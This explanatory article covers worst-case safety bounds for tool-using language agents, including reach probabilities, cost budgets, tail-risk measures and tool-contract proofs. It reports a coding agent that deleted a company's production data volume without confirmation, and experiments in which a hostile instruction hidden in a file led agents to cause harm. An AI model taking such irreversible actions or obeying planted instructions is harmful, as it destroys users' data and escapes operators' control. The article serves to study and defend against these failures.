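# Worst-case safety bounds for language agents that use tools

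## What a worst-case bound on an agent's session means

A language agent is a program in which a large language model picks actions and ordinary software carries them out. The actions are tool calls, such as reading a file, running a command or sending an e-mail. After each call, the software returns the result to the model, which picks the next call, until the task ends or somebody stops it. A worst-case safety bound is an upper limit on the probability that a specified harm occurs during one run, under stated assumptions. The idea comes from control engineering and from probabilistic model checking, a branch of computer science that computes the probabilities of events in systems that combine random outcomes with free choices.

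Worst-case bounds are still a new idea for language agents. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, reviewed 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing safe behaviour and found no system with a formally grounded guarantee for a whole task. Runtime monitoring was the most mature enforcement method they reviewed, and its guarantees cover only single steps or short stretches.

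### One session, call by call

Suppose an operator tells a file-management agent to delete an expired log from a production directory, where a house rule requires confirmation before any deletion. If nothing goes wrong, the agent reads the change request, runs `chmod` (the command that alters file permissions) to gain write access, asks for confirmation and gets it, deletes the file, and halts. This example simplifies a test environment that Baheri and Wei (2026), in *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability*, built to study worst-case bounds.

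The states, calls and results of that session, in order, form its trajectory. Many other trajectories were possible. Baheri and Wei's environment has five tools besides the halt command and cuts a session off after ten executed calls. That allows 5¹⁰, or nearly ten million, sequences of ten calls, without counting the different results each call might return. At 500 calls, the number of sequences has 350 digits. The limit on calls is called the horizon, and a bound computed for a horizon of ten calls does not cover an eleventh.

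The controller is whatever picks the next tool call, which here is the language model together with its prompt and the software around it. Baheri and Wei count any rule for picking calls as a controller, even one that uses the entire transcript, changes over time or uses randomness, as long as it does not depend on future events.

A transcript can grow without limit, so the analysis replaces it with an abstract state, which is a short list of true-or-false facts. Three facts are enough for the file agent: it has write access, it has confirmation, and it has deleted something without confirmation. All three start out false. Reading the request changes none of them, `chmod` makes the first true, the operator's answer makes the second true, and the deletion then leaves the third false. If the agent had skipped the question, the deletion would have made the third fact true. The unsafe set is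 the set of states in which that third fact is true.

The last component is the transition model, which gives the probability of each next state given the current state and the call. It relies on a strong assumption, the Markov property, that once the facts in the state and the call are known, the rest of the transcript adds no information about what happens next. If the list of facts left out confirmation, an authorized deletion and a forbidden one would look the same, and no single probability for "delete" would be right for both. The assumption doesn't restrict the controller, which may choose its calls based on anything in the transcript.

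Names for these things differ between fields. A controller is a policy in reinforcement learning and a scheduler in model checking, and a session is often an episode. One consistent set of terms, with a few that matter for later questions, is this:

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Session | One run of an agent on a task, from the first instruction to the last tool call |
| Trajectory | The sequence of states, tool calls and results that one session produces |
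| Horizon | The largest number of tool calls that a bound covers |
| Controller | Whatever chooses the next tool call, usually a language model with its prompt and software |
| Abstract state | A short list of true-or-false facts that stands in for the full transcript |
| Transition model | The probabilities of each next state, given the current state and tool call |
| Unsafe set | The states that count as a violation, such as "production data deleted" |
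| Reach probability | The probability that a session enters the unsafe set within the horizon |
| Worst-case reach probability | The highest reach probability over every controller, or every transition model, still in play |
| Confidence set | All the transition models that the data have not ruled out at a stated confidence |
| Certificate | An upper bound on reach probability, stated with its confidence level and assumptions |
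| Shield | Software between controller and tools that permits only listed calls in each abstract state |
| Expected cumulative cost | The average over sessions of the summed cost of all steps |
| Tail risk | The average cost, sometimes weighted, of the worst small share of sessions |
| Clean sheet | A test record that contains no failure, or no dangerous success |

### Reaching the unsafe set

Reachability is the study of whether a system can get from its starting state to some set of states, and with what probability. *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (2024) gives the usual definitions for a Markov decision process, a model made up of states, actions and transition probabilities. It defines bounded reachability as the set of paths that reach the target set within *k* steps, and safety as the set of paths that never reach it. *PrIC3* (2020), which presents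 a method for proving such properties, defines a system as safe if the maximal probability of ever reaching a bad state is at most a threshold λ.

The file agent is small enough to work out by hand. Suppose that each call takes effect with probability 0.88 and otherwise leaves the state as it was (Baheri and Wei let 12 percent of calls misfire), and that nothing blocks a forbidden call. The most dangerous controller gains write access and deletes without asking, repeating any call that fails. Its reach probability comes from working backwards from the horizon. Write *V*ₖ(*s*) for the highest chance of harm from state *s* with *k* calls left. It is 1 in the unsafe set, *V*₀ is 0 everywhere else, and outside the unsafe set

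$$V_k(s) = \max_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\, V_{k-1}(s').$$

When the agent has write access and one call left, the value is 0.88. With two calls left it is 0.88 + 0.12 × 0.88, or about 0.986, because the agent can retry a failed deletion. From the start, two calls give 0.88 × 0.88, about 0.774, and three give 0.88 × 0.986 + 0.12 × 0.774, about 0.960. A controller that always waits for confirmation has a reach probability of zero in the same environment. A controller that behaves like the dangerous one in one session out of a hundred, and carefully in the rest, has a reach probability of just under 0.01.

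The recursion looks at each state and each call once per step, so it works even when there are too many trajectories to list. Control engineers use safety certificates for the same reason. Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, explain that checking safety directly requires reasoning over every possible trajectory, and that a certificate replaces this with a condition on each state. Their certificate is a function over states that proves safety, whereas for agents the word usually means the bound itself.

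The bound concerns whether the agent ever enters an unsafe set, rather than how often it errs. An average describes repairable mistakes well enough, because what matters is their frequency and size, but no amount of good behaviour later in the session makes up for a call that cannot be undone. Baheri and Wei therefore assume that every unsafe state is absorbing, meaning that the system stays there whatever the agent does next, including halting. The probability of being in the unsafe set at the end is then the same as the probability of ever having entered it. Without this assumption, an agent that wiped a database and set up an empty one under the same name could finish in a state that looks clean. *J-P* (2024), a technical report on Markov decision processes, uses a similar construction. It sends every exit from a target state to a new dead end, so that a session can earn the reward at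 most once, and reach probability becomes a special case of expected reward.

Whether a call can be undone depends on the tool as well as the kind of action. In April 2026, a coding agent at PocketOS, an American maker of software for car rental firms, encountered a credential mismatch during a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of a system used to test changes. It then deleted a storage volume that held production data. ACS's *Gone in 9 seconds* relates the founder's account, according to which there was no confirmation step. The volume was hosted by Railway, whose account appears in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Deletion through the programming interface was immediate and permanent, while deletion through the web dashboard could be undone for 48 hours. Railway has since extended the 48-hour window to both, so a volume deleted through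 the programming interface now belongs in the unsafe set only after two days, rather than immediately.

Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reported that Railway got the data back, apparently in full, after early signs that it could not. So the state turned out not to be absorbing. It still seems right to include it in the unsafe set, since neither the agent nor the customer could rely on the recovery.

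Irreversible calls look rare in ordinary use. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) puts them at 0.8 percent of 998,481 sampled tool calls, as classified by the company's model Claude. Most of these are presumably harmless (an e-mail to a customer, for example, counts as irreversible). Anthropic could not join the sampled calls into sessions, so the figure does not give a reach probability. Anthropic also cautions that reassuring averages can hide the riskiest deployments.

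### What "worst case" ranges over

Two people can both claim a worst-case guarantee and mean quite different things by it. The phrase needs a completion: worst over what?

The bound may be worst-case over trajectories, which means that no possible sequence of calls and results, however unlikely, may end in the unsafe set. The file agent fails if it could delete a file without confirmation even once in a billion sessions, and it passes only if the tools themselves rule the deletion out. This reading suits permission checks and fixed rules about the order of calls. It also catches plans that a check on single calls misses, those whose steps Dantas and colleagues describe as "individually plausible yet collectively catastrophic".

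A worst case over controllers keeps the environment's probabilities but assumes the choice of calls is as bad as possible. This is the maximum in the recursion above. Baheri and Wei prove that a controller can attain it by picking a fixed call for each abstract state and number of remaining steps, so no more complex use of the transcript can cause more harm. Because the maximum includes controllers that no company would ship, the bound may be far above the risk of the agent in use. But it still holds when the model changes, which is valuable because controllers with identical tools can differ widely. When Baheri and Wei ran seven controllers without protection, for 150 sessions each, the share of sessions that ended in harm ranged from zero to 84.7 percent.

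This quantifier may differ from the one that readers from control engineering expect. In the definition that Wang and colleagues use, a state is safe if *some* control signal keeps the vehicle on the track, because the engineer will supply that signal. Nobody supplies a language model's choices in that way, so the bound has to hold for *every* controller that the surrounding software lets through.

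The true transition probabilities are also unknown, and logs only narrow them down. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), an introduction to the mathematics, collects all the transition probabilities that are plausible given the data into an uncertainty set and assumes that an adversary, traditionally called Nature, picks the worst member. Suppose the file agent's logs place the chance that a call takes effect between 0.84 and 0.92. Nature picks 0.92, because reliable tools help the dangerous controller here, and the three-call figure rises from 0.960 to 0.982. A survey with the same main title, *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024), points out that the worst case also depends on the model's semantics, which are the rules for how Nature may choose. The bound can be lower if Nature must fix the probabilities before the session starts than if it can choose new ones at every call. Baheri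 and Wei's method allows a new choice at every call, so if its bound is off, it is too high.

Finally, the starting conditions can vary. A file agent that begins with write access has a two-call worst case of 0.986 instead of 0.774. PocketOS is a real example. The agent found a token on the user's machine that gave access to the whole account, so the dangerous permission was in place before the session began. Starting conditions also include what other people have planted in the environment. Each test case in *Safety Testing LLM Agents at Scale* (2026) fixes an initial state of the environment. In the stronger of the paper's two attack settings, the adversary controls the user's messages and can add text to selected tool results or replace them, but cannot change the model, its system instructions or the code of the tools.

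Averaging over starting conditions can hide most of the danger. In 39 of 150 sessions, Baheri and Wei hid a hostile instruction in the first file the agent reads. One mid-sized open model caused harm in 31 sessions, all of them attacked. Its harm rate was 20.7 percent overall but 79.5 percent in attacked sessions, and the second rate is the one that matters to someone whose files an attacker can write to.

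If a bound covers every controller, hostile tool results often don't need separate treatment. Text that only persuades the model to make a different call turns it into another controller, which the maximum already includes. But if the attacker can change how a tool responds to a call, the transition model is wrong and a bound computed from it no longer applies.

### The risk one accepts and the chance that the data mislead

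A bound estimated from data comes with two small numbers, and people confuse them easily. Epsilon (ε) is the tolerated risk, the largest reach probability that the operator will accept for a session. Delta (δ) is the chance that the logs happened to be unrepresentative, so that the calculation produced a bound that is false. Baheri and Wei state their guarantee in this form:

$$\Pr_{\text{logs}}\Big[\,\text{worst-case reach probability} \le \varepsilon\,\Big] \ge 1-\delta.$$

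The outer probability concerns the draw of the logs, and the inner one concerns sessions. If a hundred teams each collected logs independently and computed a bound with ε = δ = 0.05, the values in their file environment, about 95 or more should be correct in stating that at most one session in twenty ends in harm, whichever permitted controller runs. For the remaining few, the guarantee does not hold, and the real risk could be anything. Badings (2023), in *Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, draws the underlying distinction between aleatoric uncertainty, or chance in the system itself, and epistemic uncertainty, or ignorance about the system. Longer logs reduce epistemic uncertainty and permit a tighter bound at the same δ, but they do not make the agent safer.

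Before any logs are collected, the chance that a later session under the resulting certificate ends in harm is at most ε + δ(1 − ε), a bound that treats harm as certain if the data turn out to be misleading. With ε and δ both at 0.05, the bound is 9.75 percent. A claim of ε = 0.001 is therefore weaker than it looks if δ is still 0.05, because the combined bound is about 5.1 percent, nearly all of it from the chance of misleading data.

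### Why length matters

A risk that looks negligible for one call may be large for a session. If every call carries a 0.001 chance of irreversible harm, a session of ten calls ends in harm with probability 1 − 0.999¹⁰, about 1 percent, and a session of 500 calls with probability 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, about 39 percent. To keep a 500-call session at 1 percent, the chance per call would have to be about 0.00002. These figures assume that each call carries the same risk whatever happened before it. Real sessions probably don't meet that assumption, since an agent that has misread its task may go wrong repeatedly. For 500-call sessions, an average of 0.001 per call is compatible with a session risk anywhere from 0.1 percent, if every call in a few sessions is harmful and no other calls are, to 50 percent, if no session contains more than one harmful call. A per-call figure alone therefore doesn't determine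 the risk of a session, and a bound has to state how many calls it covers.

The evidence for such bounds comes from proofs about the rules that tools obey, transition models estimated from logs, and learned predictors of danger. Researchers also sample sessions, stage tests and attacks, and observe agents at work. With all of these methods, there is eventually too little data on rare events.

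## Worst case, average cost and tail risk compared

Most research on safe reinforcement learning, which trains controllers by trial and error, limits an average cost rather than the probability of reaching an unsafe state. These two values can differ widely for the same agent, and both can differ widely from the tail measures that portfolio managers use for rare, large losses.

### An average budget

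A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds costs to an ordinary Markov decision process. Each call earns a reward *r*(*s*, *a*) for progress on the task and incurs a cost *c*(*s*, *a*) for harm done or resources used. The controller π has to earn as much reward as it can while its expected cumulative cost stays within a budget *d*:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le d.$$

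The constraint requires the total cost per session, averaged over sessions, to stay at or below *d*. The discount factor γ shrinks later costs, and at γ = 1 every call counts equally. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, credit the framework to Eitan Altman's 1999 work and describe it as the prevalent one in the field.

A limit on average cost is appealing partly for computational reasons. Let *x*(*s*, *a*) be the discounted frequency with which a controller makes call *a* in state *s*. Expected reward and expected cost are both weighted sums of these frequencies, so for a small, known model, the best controller within the limit can be found by solving a linear program. That controller may have to choose randomly between calls to meet the limit exactly. For larger problems, many algorithms maximize reward minus λ times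 cost, raising λ when the average cost is over the limit and lowering it when it is under.

*Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (Chen, As and Krause, 2025) applies the framework to text generation. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or part of one), and the expected discounted cost of each kind of harm must stay within its own budget. These budgets motivate the paper's method, which learns a safe region in the model's internal representations. The main experiments measure how often attacks succeed, so they don't show that any of these costs stays within its budget.

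A budget of this kind guarantees little about a single session. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that its constraint does not guarantee a cost of at most *d* on every realized trajectory. It also proves that the constraint holds in all training episodes at once with probability at least 1 − 2δ. That probability is over the randomness of learning, much as δ in a certificate is over the draw of the logs. "Safe with high probability" here means that the average cost is probably within budget, which is easy to misread as a claim about nearly all sessions.

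### Measures of a whole session

The other candidates start from the session rather than the call. Reach probability, for an unsafe set *U* and a horizon of *T* calls, is

$$p(\pi)=\Pr_\pi\big[\,s_t\in U\ \text{for some}\ t\le T\,\big].$$

The probability that a session reaches an unsafe state is also an average. In *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (NeurIPS 2023), Ganai, Gong and colleagues obtain it by scoring each session 1 if any of its states is unsafe and 0 otherwise, then taking the mean. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues write constraints on this probability and on cumulative cost in the same form, as an expectation over trajectories that must not exceed zero. They point out that the two constraints are still not equivalent. The cost constraint averages a running total for each session,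 while the probability constraint averages a single yes-or-no verdict on whether the session was unsafe.

The largest violation along a trajectory needs a function *h*(*s*) that is zero in safe states and grows with the seriousness of the breach:

$$M=\max_{0\le t\le T} h(s_t).$$

*M* measures the worst moment of a session. When outcomes are random, *M* varies between sessions, and one still has to choose between its average and its upper limit. *M* also does not reflect repetition. An agent that leaks one customer record at each of 500 calls has the same *M* as an agent that leaks one record once. Ganai and colleagues object to training on *M* because a controller can commit any number of violations smaller than its largest one without changing its score.

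Tail measures describe the distribution of the session's total cost, written *C*. Value at risk, for a tail share *q* such as 1 percent, is the cost that all but the worst share *q* of sessions stay at or below:

$$\mathrm{VaR}_q(C)=\min\{x:\Pr[C\le x]\ge 1-q\}.$$

A limit on value at risk amounts to a chance constraint, which allows at most a share *q* of sessions to cost more than the limit. Conditional value at risk is the mean cost of the worst share *q* of sessions. Kushwaha and colleagues trace its use in optimization to Rockafellar and Uryasev (2000), whose formula is

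$$\mathrm{CVaR}_q(C)=\min_x\Big\{x+\frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(C-x,0)\big]\Big\}.$$

The minimum occurs at the value at risk, which is the threshold of the tail. The formula therefore adds the average excess over that threshold, divided by *q*, to the threshold itself. At *q* = 1 the result is the mean, and as *q* approaches zero it approaches the largest possible cost. Spectral risk measures also weight sessions by how bad they are, and a defence for tool-using agents already uses one.

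Authors use these names loosely, so readers can't tell from the name alone which quantity a report bounds. *Reward Penalties on Augmented States for Solving Richly Constrained RL Effectively* (Jiang, Mai and colleagues, 2024) uses the name CVaR for a limit on E[max(*C* − *c*max, 0)], the expected excess over a fixed limit *c*max. That quantity averages over all sessions, including the harmless ones, so it can be much smaller than the mean of the tail. An expected excess of β does, however, imply a conditional value at risk of at most *c*max + β/*q*.

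The strictest candidate is a requirement on every trajectory:

$$\Pr_\pi\big[h(s_t)=0\ \text{for all}\ t\le T\big]=1.$$

A variant requires total cost to stay within a limit in every session, Pr[*C* ≤ *x*] = 1. Kushwaha and colleagues give the example of torque limits on robot joints, because exceeding them even once can ruin the hardware. Training alone rarely ensures this, and they report that many algorithms rely on external filters to block or correct actions.

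### Two agents with the same average

Suppose the cost is the number of hours needed to repair what an agent has broken. Agent A causes one hour of repairs in 10 percent of its sessions, and agent B causes 100 hours in 0.1 percent. Over 10,000 sessions, each agent is expected to cause 1,000 hours of repairs, A in about 1,000 sessions and B in about ten.

| Measure | Agent A | Agent B | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
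| Expected cumulative cost | 0.1 | 0.1 | Equal |
| Probability of any violation | 10% | 0.1% | A |
| Largest violation in any session | 1 | 100 | B |
| Value at risk, worst 1% | 1 | 0 | A |
| Conditional value at risk, worst 1% | 1 | 10 | B |
| Expected excess over a limit of 1 | 0 | 0.099 | B |
| No violation on any trajectory | Fails | Fails | Equal |
| Total cost never above 1 | Passes | Fails | B |

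In B's worst 1 percent of sessions, one in ten costs 100 and the rest cost nothing, so its conditional value at risk is 10. Its value at risk is zero because accidents occur in only 0.1 percent of all sessions. If the tail share drops to just below 0.1 percent, B's value at risk jumps to 100. A value at risk near zero may therefore mean only that disasters are rarer than the chosen tail share.

B looks a hundred times safer than A when judged by reach probability, which does not account for severity. Choosing the unsafe set carefully can correct this. If *U* includes only accidents that take more than ten hours to repair, A's reach probability falls to zero and B's stays at 0.1 percent, which reverses the ranking. An operator who cares about several grades of harm can define an unsafe set for each grade and bound the probability of reaching each one separately. This avoids deciding how many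 lost hours equal one lost database, but someone still has to decide which accidents belong in each set.

### Where the measures agree

For one important kind of cost, the contrast between average and probability disappears. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021) charges a cost of 1 for the first step in an absorbing unsafe set and nothing afterwards. As with the one-off reward described earlier, the undiscounted expected value then equals the reach probability:

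$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[C]=1\cdot p(\pi)+0\cdot(1-p(\pi))=p(\pi).$$

If a session's cost is 1 when an irreversible event occurs and 0 otherwise, the average cost is the event's probability, *p*. Tail risk, the mean cost of the worst share *q* of sessions, adds no new information because it equals *p*/*q*, or 1 if *p* is larger than *q*. An operator who cares about a single irreversible event can therefore use CMDP software with this cost to limit the event's probability, provided the software does not discount the cost.

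If violations can recur and each costs 1, the expected cost is the expected number of violations *N*, and equality gives way to a bound in one direction:

$$p(\pi)=\Pr[N\ge 1]\le\mathbb{E}[N].$$

A budget of 0.01 expected violations per session guarantees a reach probability of at most 1 percent, but it may be stricter than necessary. An agent that makes a hundred forbidden calls in one session out of a thousand, and none in the others, averages 0.1 violations per session. That is ten times the budget, even though the agent's reach probability is only 0.1 percent.

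Some papers treat a cumulative limit as looser than a reach bound. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019) replaces a chance constraint with a cumulative one and calls the new condition necessary but not sufficient for safety. This is because the paper averages over steps as well as sessions, so the condition concerns the share of time spent in the safe set. An agent that enters the unsafe set for one step in every 500-step session is safe 99.8 percent of the time but has a reach probability of 1. Making the unsafe set absorbing doesn't fully solve this, because a deletion in the last five steps of such a session still leaves 99 percent of the steps safe. *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2023) also treats the cumulative constraint as looser. According to its theoretical bounds, constraining the probability directly gives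 a better trade-off between reward and safety. Whether a cumulative limit is stricter or looser than a reach bound of the same size thus depends on whether the costs are summed or averaged over the session.

### What discounting does

Kushwaha and colleagues write that a cost of 1 on entering a failure state makes the expected cost "essentially" the discounted probability of failure. In long sessions, the discount gives late failures little weight. At γ = 0.99, a failure at step 10 has a weight of 0.90, one at step 100 has 0.37, and one at step 300 has about 0.049. An agent that is certain to wipe a database at step 300 therefore satisfies an expected discounted cost budget of 0.05.

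*Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* derives what the discounted figure measures. If *p*ₖ is the probability of a violation by step *k*, then

$$J_c=(1-\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k p_k,$$

a weighted average of the reach probabilities for all horizons, in which short horizons weigh most. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* gives an equivalent reading, in which the session has a random length drawn from a geometric distribution. With γ = 0.99, this means that each step has a 1 percent chance of being the last and that sessions run for about a hundred steps on average. A discount factor is in effect an assumption about session length, and it is a poor one for an agent that routinely works through 300 calls.

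The discounted cost still implies a bound for a fixed horizon. Any violation within *T* steps has a weight of at least γ^*T*, so

$$p_T\le J_c/\gamma^{T}.$$

At γ = 0.99 and *T* = 300, the divisor is 0.049, so a guarantee of 1 percent needs a discounted budget of about 0.0005. At γ = 0.9999, the correction is only 3 percent. It is simpler to drop the discount, which is mainly used to keep infinite sums finite and isn't needed for that when a session has a limited number of calls. The finite-horizon formulation of Mestres and colleagues allows γ = 1.

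### Two meanings of reachability

The literature uses the word "reachability" both for the claim that some controller can stay safe and for the claim that every permitted controller will. The formulas differ in a single operator:

$$\min_{\pi}\ \Pr_\pi[\text{reach }U]\qquad\text{and}\qquad\max_{\pi\ \text{permitted}}\ \Pr_\pi[\text{reach }U].$$

Reinforcement learning mostly inherits the minimum from control engineering. Brahmanage and Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Hard Constraints*, describe its usual form as

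$$V_h^*(s)=\min_\pi\max_t h(s_t),$$

the largest violation that remains under the best possible controller. If this value is zero, some controller can avoid violations for ever, and the state belongs to the persistent safety set. A state outside that set may look harmless and still be unrecoverable, like that of a ship which has not yet hit anything but can no longer turn in time.

Baheri and Wei take the maximum, which is 0.960 over three calls in the file-deletion example, where the minimum is zero. The minimum is often uninformative for tool-using agents. Baheri and Wei assume that an agent can halt safely from any state that is not already unsafe, so a controller that halts at once is always safe, and the minimum is zero everywhere outside the unsafe set. The minimum is useful to engineers working on ships or aircraft because these have no equivalent way to halt safely. It would also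 be useful for software agents if halting were dangerous, as it might be halfway through a database migration.

In a deterministic system, a rule about single calls can also reduce the maximum to zero. If the rule forbids every call that leads out of the persistent safety set, each permitted call leads to a state that has another permitted call, so every controller that follows the rule stays safe. When outcomes are random, a rule about single calls isn't enough, because a risk small enough to accept once may be too large when repeated a hundred times.

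### When an average is enough

An average budget suits harms that are tolerable and repeatable, such as duplicate messages or needless queries. Kushwaha and colleagues mention resource consumption and average violation rates as typical uses. An average budget can also be achievable where a ban is not. Ganai and colleagues note that in random environments even the best controller has some chance of a violation from a large portion of states, so requiring zero risk would rule out most of those states. When they trained a standard CMDP method with a cost limit of zero, violations were low, but the reward was close to zero.

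Jiang and colleagues use an example with three routes to a goal to show how a hard limit on cost can reduce reward. Two routes earn a reward of 8 at a cost of 5, the third earns 3 at a cost of 3, and the limit is 4. If no trip may exceed the limit, only the third route is allowed and the reward is 3. A controller that takes each higher-cost route on a tenth of its trips, and the third route on the rest, earns 4 on average. Its average cost is 3.4 by the example's figures, though the paper gives 3.8. Both values are within the limit. They conclude that the hard limit is too conservative.

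The example can equally well support the opposite conclusion. The average budget allows more than the controller in the example uses. A controller that takes an expensive route on half of its trips has an average cost of exactly 4 and earns 5.5, but exceeds the limit on those trips. This is sensible if the cost is money. If the cost is battery charge and the battery holds 4 units, the battery runs out on half of the trips.

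Ganai and colleagues make two general criticisms of CMDPs. The threshold usually needs tuning and prior knowledge of the environment, and because people normally set it above zero, it permits some violations of rules that were meant to be absolute. Irreversible harm adds another problem, because averaging over sessions often means averaging over people. An operator with ten thousand sessions can offset one large loss with many uneventful runs, but the customer whose data is gone cannot. That seems the strongest reason to give irreversible harms their own reach bound, whatever budget covers the other harms. The bound can be above zero, as long as good sessions elsewhere cannot compensate for exceeding it.

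### Attempts to combine the two

Ganai and colleagues designed their method, iterative reachability estimation, to pursue reward where safety is possible and to limit the damage where it isn't. It relies on φ\*(*s*), the probability of a violation from state *s* under the safest controller, which they define as the controller with the lowest cumulative cost. For any fixed controller this probability obeys a short recursion. It is 1 in an unsafe state, and elsewhere it is the average of the values of the possible next states. The training objective is

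$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}\big[V^\pi(s)\,(1-\varphi^*(s))-V_c^\pi(s)\,\varphi^*(s)\big],$$

where *V* is the expected discounted reward and *V*c the expected discounted cost, with the added condition that *V*c be zero with probability 1 − φ\*(*s*). If the safest controller can avoid every violation, φ\* is 0 and the controller maximizes reward at zero cost. If a violation is certain, φ\* is 1, reward drops out, and the aim is to do the least cumulative damage and return to safety if possible. In between, φ\* sets the weights.

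The experiments used simulated robots and vehicles. On one navigation task, a rival method that trains on the largest violation earned slightly more reward than the new method but accumulated over three times as many violations. In another test, two drones had to pass through a tunnel one at a time. The hard constraints were to avoid the walls and to stay more than 0.5 metres apart, and the soft constraint was to stay within 0.8 metres of each other for communication. The new method kept both drones off the walls and almost always kept them far enough apart. It broke the soft constraint midway, when one drone had to wait for the other. The drones in the comparison runs hit the wall.

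These results show a better balance between reward and violations, but they are not a safety certificate. The proof shows that training converges to a locally optimal controller, but it doesn't give a numerical limit on that controller's risk. The probability φ\* is for the safest controller, so it isn't an upper limit for any other.

Brahmanage and Kumar's budget-conditioned reachability comes closer to a statement about every permitted controller. The method adds the remaining budget *b* to the state and permits a call only if the lowest expected cost achievable after it, *Q*\*(*s*, *a*), is at most *b*. It also needs a rule for updating the budget after each call. The obvious rule, subtracting the costs actually incurred, fails when outcomes are random.

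A small case shows why. Suppose that a certain call has a 1 percent chance of irreversible harm, that harm costs 1 once, that halting is always possible, and that the starting budget is 0.01, with no discount. The lowest expected cost after the call is 0.01, so the agent may make it. If nothing goes wrong, the agent has incurred no cost, the budget is still 0.01, and the agent may make the call again. After a hundred such calls the probability of harm is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63 percent. Brahmanage and Kumar use a different rule:

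$$b'=V^*(s')+\frac{b-Q^*(s,a)}{\gamma},$$

where *V*\*(*s*′) is the lowest achievable expected cost from the next state. After a lucky outcome the new budget is 0 + 0.01 − 0.01 = 0, and the agent can't take the same risk twice. After an unlucky one it is 1, enough to cover the loss that has already happened. The average of the two is 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.01, the budget at the start. The agent thus pays for the risk when it takes it, whatever the outcome.

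The method starts from what the best controller could do, but their theorem states that every controller restricted to permitted calls keeps its expected cumulative cost within the original limit. With a one-off cost of 1 and no discount, this guarantee would bound the reach probability. The theorem assumes exact values of *Q*\* and *V*\*, but in applications the method has to learn them from recorded data.

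In tests on 38 simulated tasks, the method kept the average cost within the limit on all of them and outperformed every compared method on 16. On one task, the average normalized cost was 0.79, with a spread of ±2.10 and a safety limit of 1. If the spread is a standard deviation, some evaluations must have gone far over the limit, since costs cannot be negative.

Brahmanage and Kumar also trained a controller on about two years of ship movements in the Singapore Strait, with a cost of 1 for coming within 555 metres of another vessel. In simulated runs through congested traffic, its rate of such encounters was 26 percent, compared with 30 percent for human captains, and it reached its destination 88 percent of the time. One competing method had a rate of 11 percent but never reached the destination. A 26 percent rate may be tolerable for close passes, which the captains themselves accept in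 heavy traffic, but it would be disastrous for collisions.

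## Proofs from tool contracts and model checking

The strongest evidence that an agent will never take a forbidden action is a proof that no permitted sequence of tool calls leads to it. Such a proof doesn't rely on sampled sessions, so it involves no tolerated risk ε or chance δ of misleading data. It depends on rules that specify when each tool may run and what the tool does, and on software that enforces those rules.

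### From one safe call to every call

*ToolGate* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) attaches a contract to each tool. The idea comes from Hoare logic (Hoare, 1969), a method for proving programs correct. A contract, written {*P*} *t* {*Q*}, has a precondition *P*, which must be true before tool *t* may run, and a postcondition *Q*, which the tool's result must satisfy. ToolGate keeps its state as a list of named, typed values, such as the current directory or the city a user asked about. This list is effectively an abstract state, although its entries need not be true-or-false facts.

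When the language model asks for a tool, ToolGate retrieves a short list of candidates, removes those whose preconditions are false in the current state *S*ₖ, and picks one of the rest. The tool runs and returns a result *r*ₖ. ToolGate then checks that the result is well formed and satisfies the postcondition, and updates the state only if it does:

$$S_{k+1}=\begin{cases}\mathrm{Update}_t(S_k,r_k) & \text{if the result passes the check}\\ S_k & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

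The proof also needs an invariant, a statement about the state that should be true at all times. The example in the paper is that the state contains only verified tool results. Induction over the calls then does the rest. If the invariant is true at the start, and every permitted call that begins with it true also ends with it true, it is true after one call, therefore after two, and so on without limit:

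$$\mathrm{Inv}(S_0)\ \wedge\ \forall k\,\big[\mathrm{Inv}(S_k)\Rightarrow \mathrm{Inv}(S_{k+1})\big]\ \Longrightarrow\ \forall k\ \mathrm{Inv}(S_k).$$

The same argument applies to the file-deletion agent. The invariant is that the agent has deleted nothing without confirmation, and the deletion tool's precondition is that write access and confirmation are both true. The invariant holds at the start because the agent has deleted nothing. Reading the request, running `chmod` and asking for confirmation delete nothing. A deletion could break the invariant only if confirmation were missing, and then the precondition would block the call. A call that misfires leaves the state unchanged. The worst-case reach probability, which was 0.960 over three calls without protection, is therefore zero over any number of calls, whichever model picks them. If the job involves several files, the contract must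 also reset the confirmation after each deletion. Otherwise, a single "yes" from the operator would authorize all later deletions.

Liu and colleagues present their general theorem as a sketch, and part of it is true by construction. They define a step as safe if, whenever the precondition was true and the software accepted the result, the postcondition was true and the state changed accordingly. Since the software accepts a result only when the postcondition is true, every step counts as safe, even a call made with a false precondition. The useful content is in the invariant, so an operator worried about deletions has to supply an invariant about them.

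The experiments measure whether agents finish their tasks, not how much harm the contracts prevent, so they don't fill this gap. With OpenAI's GPT-5.2, the average success rate on three groups of tasks from MCP-Universe, a benchmark that uses live tool servers, was 57.0 percent with both checks and 37.6 percent with neither. Contracts evidently help agents finish tasks.

### What the proof takes for granted

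The induction has three premises: the real tools satisfy their contracts, the invariant is true at the start, and every action passes through the check. Any of them can fail in practice, in which case the conclusion may be false even though the logic is valid.

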